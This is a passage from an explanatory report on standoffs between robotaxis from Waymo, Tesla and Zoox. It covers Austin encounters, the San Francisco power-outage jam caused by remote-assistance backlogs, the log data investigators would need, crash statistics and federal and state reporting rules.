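An encounter reported in Austin a few days later started differently. *Wrong-lane Waymo leaves Tesla Cybercab sandwiched between two Waymos in Austin* (Alvarez, 2026) relies on photographs and the account of a passenger in the Cybercab. The photographs show one Waymo facing the Cybercab and another behind it. The passenger said the Waymo in front had turned right into the wrong lane. If so, that car's mistake created the conflict, and the second Waymo then blocked the easiest way out.

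In an earlier meeting at a narrow gap in Austin, a Tesla robotaxi gave way to a Waymo after about five minutes, according to Supercar Blondie's *Tesla Robotaxi and Waymo come head-to-head in Texas, see how they react*. Many viewers suspected that a remote operator had stepped in, but this can't be confirmed from the video. Tesla has also published clips in which its cars yield to other robotaxis. Infobae describes one Tesla stopping completely while a Waymo swings into its lane on a wide right turn, and another braking for a merging car from the company Avride. These encounters ended safely because one car held back. But Tesla chose the clips, so they don't show how often its cars are in the way.

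### San Francisco without traffic lights

The largest of these incidents was on 20 December 2025, when a power failure in San Francisco knocked out traffic lights. Bloomberg Government's *Waymos Froze, Blocked Traffic During San Francisco Power Outage* (2025) reports that up to 130,000 customers lost power. Videos showed several Waymo cars stopped in the street with their hazard lights flashing.

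Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) explains that the company's cars treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, but sometimes ask a remote worker to confirm that they have chosen the safest action. The cars crossed more than 7,000 dark junctions that day, but so many asked for confirmation at once that a backlog formed, and some waited long enough to add to the congestion. Waymo paused the service and told its cars to pull over. It later began giving them more information about power failures so that they could cross dark junctions more decisively.

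On this account, many of the cars were waiting for people at Waymo, not for one another. Such a queue can grow quickly. If remote workers can answer 20 requests a minute and 25 arrive, then after an hour 300 cars are waiting and a new request takes 15 minutes to reach the front. Each car follows the sensible rule of asking when in doubt, but they all rely on the same few people at the same time.

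In *On Waymo's Traffic Jams*, the legal scholar Bryant Walker Smith considered other explanations before Waymo published its own. The cars might have lost their radio connection or rejected the remote workers' suggestions, or the company might have assigned requests badly. He also noticed from the images that some robotaxis were blocking others. To clear such a jam, somebody may have to free particular cars first, which is difficult if the system treats every car separately. So a coordination failure may have made the delays worse, though it probably did not start them.

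Smith's remedy is a stricter definition of a safe stop. SAE J3016, the standard that defines levels of driving automation, includes a "minimal risk condition", the state a car should reach when it cannot continue. Smith wants the standard to set minimum requirements for this state. He says a system that pauses in a live traffic lane where a human driver would not should arguably count as level 3, which still depends on a person to take over, rather than level 4.

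Treating every dark traffic light as a four-way stop also doesn't settle what cars should do when a police officer is directing traffic. Hogan reports in *Waymo Is Recalling Its Robotaxis* that Waymo recalled its robotaxis in November 2026 partly because they handled such junctions badly. The remedy was a software update. This case belongs in the test plan under contradictory priority, because some cars may obey the officer while others follow the rule for a dark signal.

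### What the logs would have to contain

Video from the pavement shows where the cars went but not why. To find the cause, an investigator needs these records from every car involved:

- position, speed, steering and braking, on clocks that agree closely
- what the car detected, including the direction it thought each vehicle was facing and the width it measured for each gap
- what it predicted the others would do, and how confident it was
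- the plans it considered, the reason it rejected each one, and the right-of-way rule it applied
- messages to and from other vehicles or remote workers, with the times of sending and receipt
- equipment faults and lost connections

Differences between the cars' clocks matter because the order of events can decide the case. If two cars started moving 0.3 seconds apart and their clocks differ by 0.5 seconds, the logs may show the wrong car moving first.

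| Pattern in the logs | Likely fault |
|---|---|
| A car got the other's position or direction wrong, or mismeasured the gap | Perception |
| A car saw the scene correctly but rejected a way through that was safe whatever the other did | Planning |
| Both saw correctly, and each expected the other to go, or each expected the other to wait | Coordination |
| A car had a plan but was waiting for a remote worker's answer | Operations |

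More than one row may apply. The investigator can test each suspicion by rerunning the recorded scene in a simulator with one thing changed. If the car drives on when given the correct measurements, perception was at fault. If it still waits, the investigator next replaces the other car with one that clearly yields. If the first car then goes, the cause was probably a coordination failure, but if it stays put, it probably has a planning fault.

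In Austin, the Waymo's log would show which way the car detected the Zoox was facing and whether it classified the gap as passable, which would settle the commenter's theory. Coordination is harder to judge from one log because the investigator has to compare both cars' predictions. Waymo holds all the records when both cars are its own, but in Austin three competitors would have had to share theirs.

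### Distance driven and crashes reported

A few viral videos cannot show how common standoffs are. By June 2026, Waymo's cars had driven more than 271 million miles, according to Infobae, and Tesla claimed 3.3 million for its robotaxis in its safety report. Bystanders film only some standoffs, and editors prefer the funny ones, so dividing the number of videos by miles driven would give a meaningless rate.

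Miles are also the wrong measure of exposure, since a robotaxi can drive all day without meeting another one. If 1% of vehicles are robotaxis and they mix evenly with other traffic, one encounter in 10,000 is between two robotaxis. At 10%, it is one in 100. Texas Public Radio's *Waymo and Tesla brought driverless cars to San Antonio in 2026* (2026) reports that the number of automated Teslas registered in Texas rose from 42 in May to more than 1,500 in November. That raised the number of possible pairs from 861 to more than 1.1 million, though most pairs will never meet because the cars are spread over several cities.

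Waymo's good crash record is much better documented. Engadget's *Robotaxis aren't always a smooth ride* cites the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, an independent US research body, which found that Waymo's cars were in about 65% fewer crashes than human drivers in 2025. Waymo itself reports 94% fewer serious-injury crashes, or 95% in the version that Alvarez quotes. Critics cited by Engadget want more testing before anybody certifies these gains. But crash rates don't measure whether traffic keeps moving, and a car that stops in the road whenever it is unsure may avoid a crash and still block an ambulance.

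Raw counts are harder to interpret. Fox News reported early in 2026 that NHTSA had logged 1,429 incidents involving Waymo since 2021, with 117 injuries and two deaths, but a logged incident is not necessarily the robotaxi's fault. Companies also choose how to describe their own records. Potter's *Tesla Robotaxi Pushes Through Austin Bollards* points out that Tesla's head of AI claimed "zero notable incidents" in more than 380,000 miles without supervision, while the company had filed 22 incident reports with federal regulators. The two figures may not cover the same cars. Tesla also says its driverless taxis have caused no injuries. Even if that claim covers all 3.3 million miles, it shows only that the true rate is unlikely to be above one injury per 1.1 million miles.

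The federal Standing General Order, which NHTSA amended in 2025, requires companies to report certain crashes in which an automated driving system was in use shortly before or during the impact. It defines a crash as a physical impact that causes, or allegedly causes, damage, injury or death. A car can also count as involved if its driving contributed to an impact between others. A standoff without contact is outside the definition, so the Miami Beach and Austin encounters, as filmed, would not count. The San Francisco bump was an impact, but companies need not report every minor one.

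States can require companies to report more. California's Department of Motor Vehicles proposed in 2025 that companies also report when their vehicles become immobilised. These reports could capture some standoffs, but they would need to describe the other vehicles to distinguish a deadlock from a flat battery. In Texas, new rules require companies to register, prepare emergency plans with local police and take part in a public engagement portal, according to Texas Public Radio, but none of these three requirements involves reporting standoffs.

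Cities often learn about incidents only if a company chooses to tell them. FOX 7 Austin's *Waymo declines to meet with Austin leaders* reports that after a Waymo got in the way of emergency vehicles during a mass shooting in Austin in March 2026, the company gave officials a confidential account but declined to attend a public meeting. State law limits how far the city can regulate such companies. To learn whether robotaxis coordinate well, a regulator would have to ask each company for every stop in a live lane that lasted longer than a set time, the make of any other automated vehicle involved, and the number of other automated vehicles its cars had met.
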